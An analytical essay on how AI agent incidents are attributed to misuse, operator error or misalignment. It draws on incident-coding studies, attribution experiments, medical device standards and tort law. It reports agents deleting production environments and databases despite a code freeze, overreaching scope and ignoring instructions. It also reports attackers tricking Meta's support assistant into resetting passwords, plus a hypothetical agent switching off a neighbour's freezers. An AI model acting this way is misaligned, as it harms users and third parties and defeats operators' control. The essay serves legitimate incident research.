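Manaseki-Holland and colleagues conclude in the 2016 study that reviewers should stop estimating whether a death was preventable, which they call "a hubristic endeavour", and should rate the quality of care instead. This is sensible for a hospital that wants to improve, because a reviewer can see that nobody acted on a test result without having to imagine how the patient would have fared otherwise. Someone analysing an AI incident could likewise record that an agent had needlessly broad permissions, and analysts would probably agree more on that than on what caused the harm. But poor care doesn't always cause the death that follows it, so anyone who needs to know the cause would still have to estimate whether better care would have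 prevented the death.

### Was it the device or the person using it?

The closest medical parallel to operator error and misuse comes from the rules for designing devices such as infusion pumps. IEC 62366-1 (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2015) covers how manufacturers should deal with the risks of people using their products, and it separates "use error" from "abnormal use".

Under the definition that MedDeviceGuide reproduces, a use error is something a user does or fails to do that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A malfunction of the device itself is not a use error. Use errors count as part of normal use, so the manufacturer has to assess and reduce the risk. If nurses keep entering ten times the right dose because the decimal point is hard to see, the manufacturer has a design problem.

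The process does not cover abnormal use. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, breaks the definition of abnormal use into three conditions: the user deliberately acts or refrains from acting, this violates normal use, and the manufacturer could not reasonably reduce the risk further through the design of the user interface.

Abnormal use is broader than misuse because it includes cases where the user intends no harm. For example, a nurse might deliberately switch off a pump's alarm, against the instructions, so that a patient can sleep, and then miss a blockage. This is the same kind of case as the pilot's violation in HFACS.

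Whether the nurse's act was abnormal use depends on the pump's design. If the manufacturer could easily have made the alarm switch itself back on after two minutes, the last condition fails and the manufacturer remains responsible for the risk. Two analysts could therefore agree on what the nurse did and why, but choose different labels because they disagree about what a reasonable designer would have built. The Johner Institute remarks that the committee's reason for including this condition "remains a secret", but the condition does stop manufacturers from disclaiming responsibility for every deliberate shortcut. A manufacturer has an interest in the label, so it is not the best judge of whether the condition holds.

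The label also depends on the country. According to Medtec China, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance limits abnormal use to abuse or sabotage of a device, while the international standard includes a much wider range of intentional acts. What the nurse did would almost certainly not count as abnormal use under the US guidance, but it might under the international standard.

If Amazon's coding agent were a medical device, the device standard would oblige Amazon to investigate why its product made the user error behind the outage so easy. The spies who used Claude Code meet the first two conditions for abnormal use because they acted deliberately and broke Anthropic's rules. The last condition is harder to apply, because a device's interface can block or permit an act, whereas Anthropic relied partly on the model to detect the attack and refuse.

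The device categories also don't fit a step that the agent chose well. Kiro's decision to delete the environment was not a use error, because no user made it. Nor was it clearly a malfunction, because it could have happened without anything in the software breaking. When an infusion pump delivers the wrong dose, an engineer can usually test whether it followed its settings. An agent's settings may permit both the harmful step and the harmless one, so the same test may not show whether the agent malfunctioned.

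## How consistently have AI incidents been coded?

No published study appears to have had independent human analysts sort the same agent incidents into misuse, operator error and misalignment. The nearest evidence comes from four 2026 projects that did related coding. Wang and colleagues labelled the causes of agent incidents, Tang and colleagues coded breakdowns between developers and coding agents, and Kumar and colleagues recorded whether the agent had acted in each case in their registry. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, identified the companies behind 9,001 AI incidents of all kinds and compared 1,901 of those incidents with the risks the companies had disclosed to investors.

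| Project | Who coded | Cases coded twice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two AI models from different companies | 252 incidents | κ from 0.65 (did an agent's decision cause the harm?) to 0.88 (type of adversary) |
| Tang and colleagues | Two researchers | 100 episodes | 65% on cause, 92% on whether the episode was resolved |
| Kumar and colleagues | One curator, then a reviewer who saw the labels | 487 records | None reported |
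| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two AI models from one company | About 900 incidents | κ of 0.86–0.92 on providers, 0.66–0.84 on deployers |

### Did the agent cause the harm at all?

Before calling an incident misalignment, an analyst has to conclude that the agent did something to cause it. Wang and colleagues had two models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, judge whether the agent had done so, yes or no. Agreement between the models (κ) was 0.65, the lowest for any of the six labels used. It was highest, at 0.88, for the type of adversary: none, the author of text the agent had read, a tool supplier, someone talking to the agent, or the agent's owner.

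The models probably agreed on more of the yes-or-no answers than a κ of 0.65 suggests, because most of the answers were yes. At least 199 of the 244 incidents that passed verification (82%) were coded yes. If each model said yes about that often, a κ of 0.65 means they agreed on about 90% of incidents. Agreement on "no", which is more useful for deciding which incidents to stop blaming on an agent, would be only about 71%.

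Kumar and colleagues had trouble with much the same question, though they used a human curator. Their registry gives each record one of four roles: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on the AI's output, or a person only prompted a response from it. The distinctions can be fine. For example, fetching something from the web without a click counts as the agent acting, as long as no human choice came in between. The curator flagged 113 of the 487 records (23%) as debatable on this point.

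Kumar and colleagues then calculated how much the flagged records could affect the share of agent-action records that involved realised harm, meaning that somebody suffered a real consequence rather than a researcher showing that one was possible. They had coded 380 records as agent action, of which 124 (33%) involved realised harm. Without the flagged records, 315 remain, of which 100 (32%) involved realised harm. The share could range from 27%, if the only flagged records counted as agent action are those without realised harm, to 42%, if the only ones counted are those with it.

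These bounds are more useful than a κ to a reader who wants the total, because they hold however anyone settles the 113 disputes. They don't account for records that the curator miscoded without recognising them as borderline, or for which records the registry includes. The choice of sources may matter more than the disputed labels. Among the records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved realised harm, but the figure would be 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records.

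The registry has no agreement statistic because nobody coded it independently a second time. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked all 487 records while able to see those labels. An agreement figure from that check would partly have measured the second person's deference to the curator, so Kumar and colleagues were right to leave it out. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which is another reason for outsiders to want an independent recoding.

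### Why did the agent go wrong?

Tang and colleagues come closest to testing people on operator error and misalignment. They collected 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. GPT-5.4, an AI model, searched these for episodes in which the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it did, and confirmed 16,118 episodes in a second check. Tang and colleagues call all of these "misalignment", even when the trouble began with a vague request, so their list of causes includes some that other analysts would call the user's mistake. The last column gives the nearest ordinary description of each cause.

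| Cause | Share of episodes | Nearest description |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | 36% | Misalignment or incapacity |
| Cannot determine | 27% | None |
| Underspecified instruction | 15% | Operator error, by the user |
| Premature action | 11% | Misalignment or incapacity |
| Scope overreach | 9% | Misalignment |
| Context loss | 4% | Incapacity |
| Default-driven override | 2% | Misalignment |

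Some episodes have two causes, so the full shares add up to 106%.

The two researchers agreed on cause in 65% of only 100 episodes, so the true rate could be between about 55% and 74%. They could each choose up to two causes, and only exact matches counted as agreement. If one chose "underspecified instruction" and the other chose both that and "premature action", they were counted as disagreeing. The study doesn't report κ, but if the researchers used each cause about as often as GPT-5.4 did, chance agreement would be around 22% and κ about 0.55.

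Agreement fell as the questions required more interpretation. Two annotators differed on only 6 of 200 episodes when judging whether each was a genuine breakdown, although nearly all of them were and many were probably easy to judge. The two researchers agreed 79% of the time on what the agent had done wrong and 65% of the time on why. Similarly, hospital reviewers agree less on whether someone could have prevented a patient's injury than on whether care caused it.

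The 65% doesn't show which causes the researchers confused. If one wrote "scope overreach" and the other "instruction-following failure", both blamed the agent and differed only on the details. If one wrote "underspecified instruction" and the other "instruction-following failure", they disagreed about whether the developer or the agent was at fault. A full table of the researchers' answers would show how common each kind of disagreement was.

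Two of the study's published examples show how easily that second kind could arise. In one, a developer asked whether a page of memes could be paginated, and the agent made it scroll endlessly. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. GPT-5.4 attributed the problem to an underspecified instruction. That is a fair reading, but "paginate" ordinarily means dividing something into pages, so an analyst could also reasonably blame the agent.

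The other example is more serious. A developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent changed the cloud settings, which replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed earlier data. It then proposed changes that would have deleted the store again. GPT-5.4 labelled this an instruction-following failure, a category for cases where the agent ignored a clearly stated instruction. But GPT-5.4 also wrote that the agent should have *inferred* the constraint once the data loss became visible. If the developer hadn't stated the constraint before the first deletion, "premature action" fits that deletion better. The instruction-following label is easier to defend for what the agent did after the developer complained.

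"Instruction-following failure" is also a residual category. Coders use it when an agent didn't follow a clear instruction and no more specific cause, such as lost context, explains the failure. They don't have to decide whether the agent could have followed the instruction, so this category, the largest in the study, includes both agents that disregarded an instruction and agents that couldn't follow it.

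It is sensible to let coders answer "cannot determine". Tang and colleagues told coders to prefer it to speculation. GPT-5.4 used it for about half of the episodes in which the agent's code was faulty, since a chat log often shows that code failed without showing why. Wang and colleagues offered no such option for root cause, so their labellers had to pick one of eleven causes even when the record contained little evidence. If one cause is the obvious guess, two labellers may both choose it, so a high κ would not rule out guessing.

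### What the tie-break rules decide

A codebook needs tie-break rules for incidents that fit two labels. These rules make coders more consistent, but they can settle a disputed question before anyone has looked at the incident.

Wang and colleagues have analysts choose the cause closest to the agent's decision, which can raise agreement while hiding causes in how people set up the agent. If an agent deletes the wrong database after receiving an unclear task, the cause is coded as "wrong target", and the label omits the unclear task. Suppose that 100 incidents each have two true causes, one in the agent's conduct and one in the set-up. If two analysts choose freely, and each names the set-up at random 40% of the time, they will agree on about 52 incidents. Under the closest-cause rule, both will name the agent's conduct every time. Agreement rises from 52% to 100%, and the share of incidents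 attributed to the set-up falls from 40% to zero, although neither analyst has learned anything new about the incidents.

The wording of the definitions adds to this tilt. Each one completes a sentence that begins "The agent's action produced the harm because", so even excessive permissions count as something the agent did. Wang and colleagues also leave two causes out of the pool of incidents they might reconstruct. One is a failure in the vendor's own infrastructure, the cause that lies most clearly outside the agent. This suits their purpose, which was to see whether current models would make the same decisions again, but it makes their counts a poor guide to how often operators are at fault.

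Allmendinger and colleagues publish different rules for sorting incidents into the 24 types of risk in MIT's domain taxonomy. Coders first ask "who drove it". They place the incident under malicious use if a person deliberately used AI to do harm, and elsewhere if the system failed or misbehaved on its own. A later rule separates wrong information from wrong actions, and places "an agent deleting files" under lack of capability or robustness.

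That last rule favors one side of the dispute over misalignment. The same codebook has a category for systems that pursue an objective against their operators' or users' intent, and an agent that disobeys orders and deletes files so that it can finish its task would fit it well. Under the rule, two coders will instead agree that the agent lacked capability or robustness, without having to check whether it could have done otherwise. The AI Incident Database's machine-assigned label for the Replit deletion is also lack of capability or robustness.

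Coders using the other codebooks would describe the Replit deletion differently. Wang and colleagues use a code freeze as their example of "instruction disregard", so their labellers would probably apply that label here. Coders using Tang and colleagues' codebook would most likely call the deletion an instruction-following failure. Kumar and colleagues classify the agent as semi-autonomous, because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, within a task the user had delegated. None of these labels covers the shared database. The members of each team could also agree perfectly with one another and still contradict another team about whether the agent disobeyed or lacked the ability to do the task.

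### Who was the operator, and was it misuse?

An analyst who suspects operator error has to know who the operator was. Allmendinger and colleagues use the EU AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer", which roughly mean developer and operator. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, identified both parties from the incident records and the news articles cited in them.

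The models agreed more about providers (κ between 0.86 and 0.92 over three runs) than about deployers (κ between 0.66 and 0.84). This is probably because a product usually carries its maker's name, while a news story may not mention who was running it. The codebook also needs more rules for deployers. A company that runs a system on other people, such as a platform that ranks their posts, is the deployer. Someone who uses an AI tool to scam people for money is also a deployer, but someone who makes a fake image out of private revenge is not. A journalist who tests a released product is its deployer, while a company that tests its own product before release is both provider and deployer.

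For deployers, κ was 0.66 in one run and 0.84 in another, even though the codebook and sample stayed the same. This spread is a concern because a team that ran the comparison once could have published either figure. On Landis and Koch's scale, which they called arbitrary, 0.66 is "substantial" and 0.84 is "almost perfect".

Databases also differ in whom they count as a deployer. In April 2026 hackers began taking over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords. The AI Incident Database lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta, because the hackers exploited a system that Meta was running. The two records describe the same facts, but anyone who uses the deployer field to assign responsibility will get a different answer from each.

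The codebook has a separate label for misuse. Coders decide whether the harm came from the use that the provider intended or from misuse, and if it was misuse, whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. In their description of the method, Allmendinger and colleagues give agreement figures for the type of risk, who suffered the harm, where the harm arose, the provider and the deployer, but not for misuse.

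Even high agreement between coders on whether harm came from intended use or misuse would not show that they can distinguish misuse, operator error and misalignment. Harm from a system's errors, bias or design counts as intended use, so a badly configured agent and one that disobeyed its instructions could get the same label. The definition of misuse also covers more than deliberate harm. A manager who uses an agent to run payroll when its provider sells it only for drafting emails has used it outside its purpose, and could be coded as misusing it even if they meant no harm.

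The κ of 0.88 for the type of adversary is better evidence that coders can recognise deliberate harm. But it comes from AI models reading written records, and people who record an attack usually mention the attacker. Agreement could be much lower for incidents with little evidence of intent, such as when a user says that a damaging instruction was a mistake.

### Can AI labellers stand in for people?

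AI models did most of the labelling in three of the four projects, which is hard to avoid when there are thousands of incidents to read. The models seem good at some of the work. On 100 incidents, Claude Opus 5.5 and a human coder reached a κ of 0.92 across the labels that Allmendinger and colleagues assigned. This suggests that the model can reliably read a news story and record who was involved and what kind of harm occurred, although a combined figure can be high even if agreement on one label is weak.

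Models do less well at identifying why something went wrong. The two researchers working with Tang and colleagues coded their 100 episodes, then discussed their differences and settled on final answers. GPT-5.4 matched those answers on cause 72% of the time. This can't be compared directly with the researchers' 65% agreement, which measures how often they matched each other, not the final answers. If they settled each of their 35 disagreements by adopting one of their two original answers, each researcher matched the final answers 82.5% of the time on average, noticeably more often than the model did.

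More worryingly, splitting up the prompt changed the recorded cause about as often as switching to another company's model did. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 label the same episodes, the two models' labels for cause matched 60% of the time. They also had GPT-5.4 relabel 500 episodes, using a separate prompt for each label instead of one prompt for everything, and its labels for cause matched its earlier ones 61% of the time.

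Tang and colleagues plausibly explain this by the order of the work: a coder has to work out what went wrong before deciding why, so the labels depend on each other. This also means that models given identical prompts, like the two labellers Wang and colleagues used, may agree partly because of the prompt.

The wording of a prompt can also change which cases count as incidents. The second check by GPT-5.4 used a prompt that listed eight kinds of invalid claim, such as blaming an agent for not finishing a task when the session had simply ended early. When Tang and colleagues removed the list, the model accepted 74% of episodes instead of 56%. They reviewed 30 of the newly accepted episodes by hand and found that 27 were false alarms, so a catalogue made without the list would have contained many breakdowns that never happened.

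The models that labelled incidents for Wang and colleagues saw the annotation guide and a record of each incident, not the original reports or the agent's logs. Other AI agents had already checked the records against more detailed sources and corrected 76 of the 253, mostly for a wrong number, date or model name. The corrections made the records more accurate, but the κ values still measure only how consistently the models sorted summaries. Both labellers would miss anything a summary left out, as in the aviation studies where raters classified factors that someone else had identified.

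Two labellers who usually agree on each label can still differ somewhere on many records. The two models differed on at least one of the six labels in 134 incidents, more than half of the catalogue. This is about the rate expected if they agreed on each label 88% of the time and their disagreements were independent, because they would then agree on all six labels in about 46% of incidents (0.88⁶). The tie-breaker, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, gave a third answer for 22 labels. These went to another model and then to one of the researchers for a final decision, so people decided very few of the labels.

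The labelling models may also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's products were involved in 53 of the incidents, OpenAI's in 50 and Google's in 22, and these three companies made the two labellers and the tie-breaker. Nothing suggests that the labels were biased in the companies' favour. But a model might have learned its maker's way of describing an incident, and Anthropic's and Amazon's accounts show how much a company's description can affect the label. Researchers could easily test for bias by taking the incidents that involve a model's maker and comparing how often that model and the others attribute them to the agent.

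Allmendinger and colleagues required their models to support every label with an exact quotation from the incident's record or articles, and a label was void if the quotation wasn't there. Other catalogues could copy this safeguard. It catches invented evidence but not real quotations that fail to support the label, though having the quotations lets a reader find such mistakes without starting from scratch.

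### Labels in the public databases

Many people who look up an AI incident will see labels from older schemes. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses an AI model to apply MIT's causal and domain taxonomies to records from the AI Incident Database. Allmendinger and colleagues offer some indirect support for the domain labels, because their two models reached a κ of 0.88 to 0.90 when sorting incidents into the same 24 types. But those models followed detailed tie-break rules, and the result may not apply to the tracker, which uses a different model and prompt.

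It also doesn't carry over to the causal taxonomy, whose entity and intent fields are the most relevant to attribution. There appears to be no published figure for how often independent human coders agree with each other, or with the tracker, on either field. Without one, it is hard to know how far to trust a statistic such as the 71% of incidents that the database attributes to AI.

CSET, a Georgetown centre, took a more promising approach with a framework that predates Hoffmann's work there on six mechanisms of harm. Two annotators coded the same incidents. However, this seems not to have produced an agreement figure for causes, and the framework would not have produced one for the choice between misuse, operator error and misalignment. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, the framework separates harm that happened from harm that could have happened, and includes a judgement of how autonomous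 the system was. An analyst can answer both questions about the Replit deletion without deciding who or what was at fault.

The GMF (goals, methods and failures) taxonomy, by Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor, has annotators record what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. They mark each cause as known or potential and write a rationale based on the evidence. Tang and colleagues grade the evidence for each cause as direct, contextual or speculative. Both practices let a reader discount the weaker attributions.

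GMF lists mainly technical causes, so an annotator can explain how a system failed without deciding whether its operator should have prevented the failure. GMF also appears to lack a published test in which annotators independently explain the same failures. Its written rationales don't show whether a second analyst would have given the same explanation, so they cannot replace such a test.

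## What sways people when they divide causation between a user and an AI?

When a codebook's rules don't settle a case, analysts rely on ordinary intuitions about causes. Psychologists study these intuitions by giving people short stories and changing one detail at a time. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five such experiments with members of the public in the UK and the US.

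In the base story, a man named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself that the best way is to hack bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants used separate 0-to-100 scales to rate how far Henry and the AI each caused the loss, so the two ratings didn't have to add up to 100. They also rated blame, foreseeability, and how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution.

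The first experiment had 50 participants and used only the base story. The other four had about 160 participants each and changed who did what, or how the story described it. The table shows the average causal ratings.

| Story | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base story | 42 | 80 | – |
| Henry orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | – |
| AI chooses the means | 51 | 80 | – |
| AI chooses the goal and the means | 48 | 78 | – |
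| Roles swapped: AI orders the hacking, Henry does it | 84 | 56 | – |
| Roles swapped: AI asks for money, Henry chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | – |
| Developer added, Henry orders the hacking | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Developer added, AI chooses the means | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| AI in two parts, Henry orders the hacking | 89 | 52 and 57 | – |
| AI in two parts, AI chooses the means | 25 | 69 and 78 | – |

### Who chose the hacking

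In the second experiment, participants rated Henry as the larger cause when he ordered the hacking (82, against 62 for the AI) and the AI as the larger cause when it chose the means (80, against 51 for Henry). In another version, Henry only mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI starts seeking power and decides to hack the bank for funds. The ratings hardly differed from those in the case where the AI chose the means, at 78 for the AI and 48 for Henry.

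Participants therefore cared a lot about whether the AI chose the means, and very little about whether it also chose the goal. Anthropic's early point that the models in its security tests had no goal of their own would probably not have reassured most of these participants.

The story in which Henry orders the hacking also calls him "a malicious user", so some of the rise in his rating may come from that label rather than the order.

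### The same act by a human and by an AI

The third experiment swapped the roles. The human got a higher average rating than an AI that had done the same thing: 22 points higher for carrying out an order to hack, 26 for giving the order, 13 for choosing to hack, and 24 for the harmless request.

Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI as less autonomous than a person. A person can refuse a criminal order, whereas an AI may seem to have no choice. That view is reasonable for a simple tool, but developers train models to refuse such orders. An analyst who assumes an AI can't refuse has ruled out misalignment before reading the logs.

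Experiments using different stories give mixed results on whether people judge a human differently when the other party is an AI. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people about mistakes by two-member bank lending teams. Across four studies, people held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI instead of a person, even when they imagined being the human themselves. But Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found that blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether that party was human or machine.

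These results may be compatible. Meier and colleagues suggest that people hold machines to human standards when they see them as autonomous, and in the role-swap experiment the gap was smallest for the party that chose to hack. Still, the size of the bias seems to depend on the story, so nobody can correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to the AI.

### Adding a negligent developer

In the fourth experiment, participants also learned what the AI's developer had done. In one version, the AI chooses the means, the developer hasn't done adequate security tests, and Henry goes grocery shopping while the AI works unsupervised. The developer received 82, slightly but not significantly more than the AI that did the hacking. In the other version, Henry orders the hacking, and the developer has released the AI despite knowing from tests that it could suggest attacks on banks. The developer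 received 78.

Participants saw the developer as about equally causal whether it had ignored a known danger or failed to look for one, but they thought a developer that knew of the danger could better foresee the harm (81 against 62).

Carro and Lagnado also conclude that adding the developer made Henry seem less causal, because his rating fell from 51 in the second experiment to 38 here, while the AI's rating did not change significantly. This comparison is weak because the story in the second experiment ended with a paragraph about Henry's political ambitions, which the developer story omits. The base story also omits that paragraph, and Henry's rating there was 42. A fall from 42 to 38 could easily be chance. But the developer story also makes Henry careless, which may have raised his rating and hidden some of the developer's effect.

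### Describing the same AI in more detail

The fifth experiment is the most troubling for incident analysis. Participants read that an AI agent usually has two parts, a language model that interprets the request and plans the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carries them out. Henry made the same harmless request as before, but his rating was 25, about half the 51 he received in the second experiment.

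The paragraph about his ambitions is missing here too, so the base story is again the fairer comparison. Against that story, Henry's rating falls from 42 to 25, a drop of 17 points with a 95% interval from about 6 to 28. The effect is probably real, but smaller than the published comparison suggests. Some doubt remains because the two groups joined separately, and the later one was almost nine years older on average.

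Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over more parts and so left less for Henry. But the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. They added up to about 123 in the base story and 172 in the two-part story, so participants could have rated an extra component without lowering Henry's rating. Henry does the same thing in both stories, but the longer one describes the AI's wrongdoing more fully, including how the tool took users' credentials and made unauthorised transfers, which could also explain his lower rating.

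Reports of real incidents differ in the same ways. One account of the OpenClaw deletions might say only that Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails, while another explains how compaction removed her instruction. Readers of the second might give less weight to her decision to trust the agent with a full inbox. Some of that shift would be justified, because the lost instruction is relevant evidence. The experiment suggests that part of it could come just from reading more about how the agent works, though nobody seems to have tested this with a real incident.

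When Henry ordered the hacking, describing the AI in two parts did not significantly change his rating. The level of detail therefore seems to matter less in plain misuse than in cases where the user wanted nothing harmful, which are the cases where analysts have to choose between operator error and misalignment.

### Bad outcomes make reviewers harsher

Knowing how an incident ended also affects how people judge what came before. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists did not know the purpose of the study.

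The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed to permanent and rose by 28 points when it was changed to temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

The case summaries described the same care. A worse injury can be some evidence of worse care if a summary leaves things out, but that seems far too weak to justify a shift of about 30 points. These reviewers were specialists judging their own field, so the bias isn't confined to the public.

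The same bias could affect a catalogue of AI incidents. The OECD's record of the Replit incident mistakenly describes the loss as permanent. An analyst who relied on that record might judge the set-up, or the agent, more harshly than one who knew about the recovery, even though the conduct was the same.

### Norm-breaking acts look more like causes

*Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) reviews research on why people pick out some contributing factors as causes and ignore others. In one experiment it describes, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist later has none left to write down an important message. Both acts were necessary for the problem, but participants tended to say that the professor, not the assistant, caused it.

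A wish to blame wrongdoers doesn't fully explain this pattern. In another experiment, a wife buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and her husband either buys or steals the right half. Participants thought she did less to cause the couple to own a pair if he had stolen his half, even though owning the pair harms nobody. People also see rare events as more causal than common ones, whether or not anyone did wrong.

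Knobe and Shapiro explain this with a model by Thomas Icard and colleagues. People wondering whether an act caused something imagine alternatives, and they more readily imagine things being normal. An abnormal act therefore makes them think about what would have happened without it. If an outcome needs both an act C and another factor A, the causal strength of C is

(1 − c) + c × a

Here c and a measure how normal C and A are, from 0 to 1. The first term is the weight people give to imagining C absent, in which case the outcome would not occur. The second term is the weight they give to imagining C present, multiplied by the chance that they also imagine A present.

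If Henry's request for money has a normality of 0.9 and the AI's hacking 0.1, Henry's causal strength is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and the AI's is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The AI scores higher, as in the base result. If Henry orders the hacking, both acts have a normality of 0.1 and both parties score 0.91. But participants gave Henry 82 and the AI 62, so broken norms can't be the whole explanation. Views about the AI's autonomy probably account for some of the gap.

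The model also helps explain why analysts who accept different norms can look at the same facts and name different causes. If excessive permissions became common enough to seem normal, people would name them as a cause less often, even though the permissions would contribute just as much to the harm.

Knobe and Shapiro argue that courts judge proximate cause in much the same way. If they are right, these intuitions are relevant to legal liability as well as to incident catalogues.

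### Average ratings hide disagreement

None of these experiments measured whether trained analysts would agree about an AI incident. Carro and Lagnado used lay participants, and all their stories were about the same bank. They cite earlier studies in which people blamed self-driving vehicles more than humans, and another in which people blamed a farming robot less than a human for the same decision. The setting matters, so people may react differently to an accidental database deletion than to a bank robbery.

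The participants also disagreed widely. In the base story, their causal ratings of Henry had a standard deviation of 33 points, so two people picked at random would differ by roughly 35 points on average.

Suppose that each participant had named whichever party they rated as more causal. If the differences between their two ratings followed a bell curve, about 78% would have named the AI in the base story, and two random participants would have agreed 66% of the time. Two people choosing at random between Henry and the AI would agree 50% of the time. In the second experiment, agreement would have been between 58% and 63%, depending on the version. Agreement would have been high, at about 93%, only when Henry chose to hack the bank himself. People can therefore often disagree about a single incident even when the average ratings for the two parties are far apart.

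Trained analysts with a codebook might do better, and they would have logs and reports instead of a few paragraphs. But real evidence is less clear than these stories, which explicitly describe what the AI decided.

### What a codebook could blunt

The effect of detail is probably one of the easier ones to reduce. A codebook could require a summary of every incident under the same headings, covering the user, operator, developer and agent, and specify in advance whether to treat the agent as one party or several. The summaries would still lack any facts that a company has kept private, so the best-documented party could attract too much attention, or too little.

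Outcome bias is harder to remove, since an incident's outcome is usually the reason it was catalogued. Researchers could still hide the severity of the harm from analysts, or have them judge the agent's conduct from a log that stops at the harmful step. Relying on analysts' experience would be less effective. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people accounts of hospital incidents with different outcomes and found that the bias was smaller among patient-safety experts but still present.

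Making analysts write down their reasons may not help either. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors scored trainee doctors' reasoning out of 10, with 6 as the pass mark. Identical reasoning scored 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The supervisors then wrote feedback and scored the trainees again, but the scores did not change significantly.

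The choice of question may matter more. In the hospital incidents that Lea and colleagues used, a worse outcome raised ratings of staff responsibility but not ratings of how avoidable the incident was. Avoidability ratings were already high, at about 4 out of 5, so this is only weak evidence that some questions are less sensitive to the outcome.

A codebook could also reduce disagreement about norms by listing them, such as a rule that an agent needs a second approval before it deletes live data. Clear standards may limit outcome bias too. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* reports that 191 doctors rated care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases, but not in the fourth, which the researchers had designed as excellent care. But if the list omits a norm, analysts may all overlook a cause that broke it.

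Asking whether the harm would have happened without a given act doesn't avoid these problems, because people answer that question inconsistently too. In the base story, Henry's request triggered the hacking, but participants rated the likelihood that the loss would have happened without him at 38 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 38. Some may have assumed that another user would have made a similar request. A codebook would have to specify what to imagine in place of the act, such as Henry making no request and everyone else behaving as they did.

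The tendency to judge humans and AIs differently is probably the hardest to correct. A codebook can require analysts to ask whether each party chose the step and whether it could have refused. To answer the second question for an AI, analysts need evidence about that model in that situation, not a blanket rule that all agents can refuse or that none can.

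## When does the law say that a later act breaks the chain of causation?

Courts face a similar problem when one person creates a danger and a later act turns it into harm. In tort law, which covers civil claims for injury and damage, a judge or jury usually first decides whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If it wouldn't have, the conduct is a but-for cause. They then decide whether the conduct is closely enough connected to the harm to carry liability, which would make it a proximate cause. If another act came between the conduct and the harm, they also decide whether that act is a superseding cause, which would relieve the defendant of liability.

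The but-for step excludes very little, since even a defendant's grandparents are but-for causes of whatever the defendant did. Occasionally it excludes something that courts would count as a cause. If two fires merge and either alone would have burned the house down, neither is a but-for cause, but courts generally treat both as causes. Most of the argument is about the later steps, for which courts have several tests.

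### One case for every test

An invented case makes them easier to compare. Mara rents a bakery on an industrial estate. The estate's management company runs an AI agent for its tenants, and Mara asks the agent to get her electricity bill below $2,000 this month. Part of the bill depends on the whole estate's peak demand. The company has let the agent control the equipment in every unit, although this task only requires control of the equipment in Mara's. The agent reads that the freezers next door belong to a fishmonger, switches them off overnight to lower the peak, and $40,000 of fish spoils. The fishmonger had not consented, so we assume that switching off the freezers was unlawful.

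Mara is the user, the management company is the operator, and the software firm that built the agent is the developer. Mara's request, the company's permissions and the agent's choice are all but-for causes of the loss.

### Foreseeability

The best-known American case on foreseeability is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales further along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court decided by four votes to three that the railway owed her no duty of care, because nobody could have foreseen that careless handling of a plain parcel endangered a woman standing well away from it. The majority did not rule on proximate cause, but lawyers cite the case on that question too.

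*Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980) applies foreseeability to an intervening act. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a roadworks site, where boiling enamel badly burned a worker. The contractor argued that the driver had caused the injury. The same New York court held that an intervening act breaks the chain only if it is extraordinary or far removed from the defendant's conduct. A car entering a poorly protected site is neither, and the contractor could be liable without having foreseen the seizure or the enamel.

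Whether the management company could foresee the spoiled fish depends on how one describes what happened. It is easy to foresee that the agent would interfere with another tenant's equipment, but probably not that it would turn off a fishmonger's freezers to reduce a peak-demand charge.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that courts should use the general description when an AI departs from its instructions. Companies sell these systems knowing that misalignment happens, even though they can't predict which form it will take. If courts required them to foresee the exact failure, companies could escape liability for almost every failure. Lior adds that existing law allows this approach, because the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, leaves the level of generality to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

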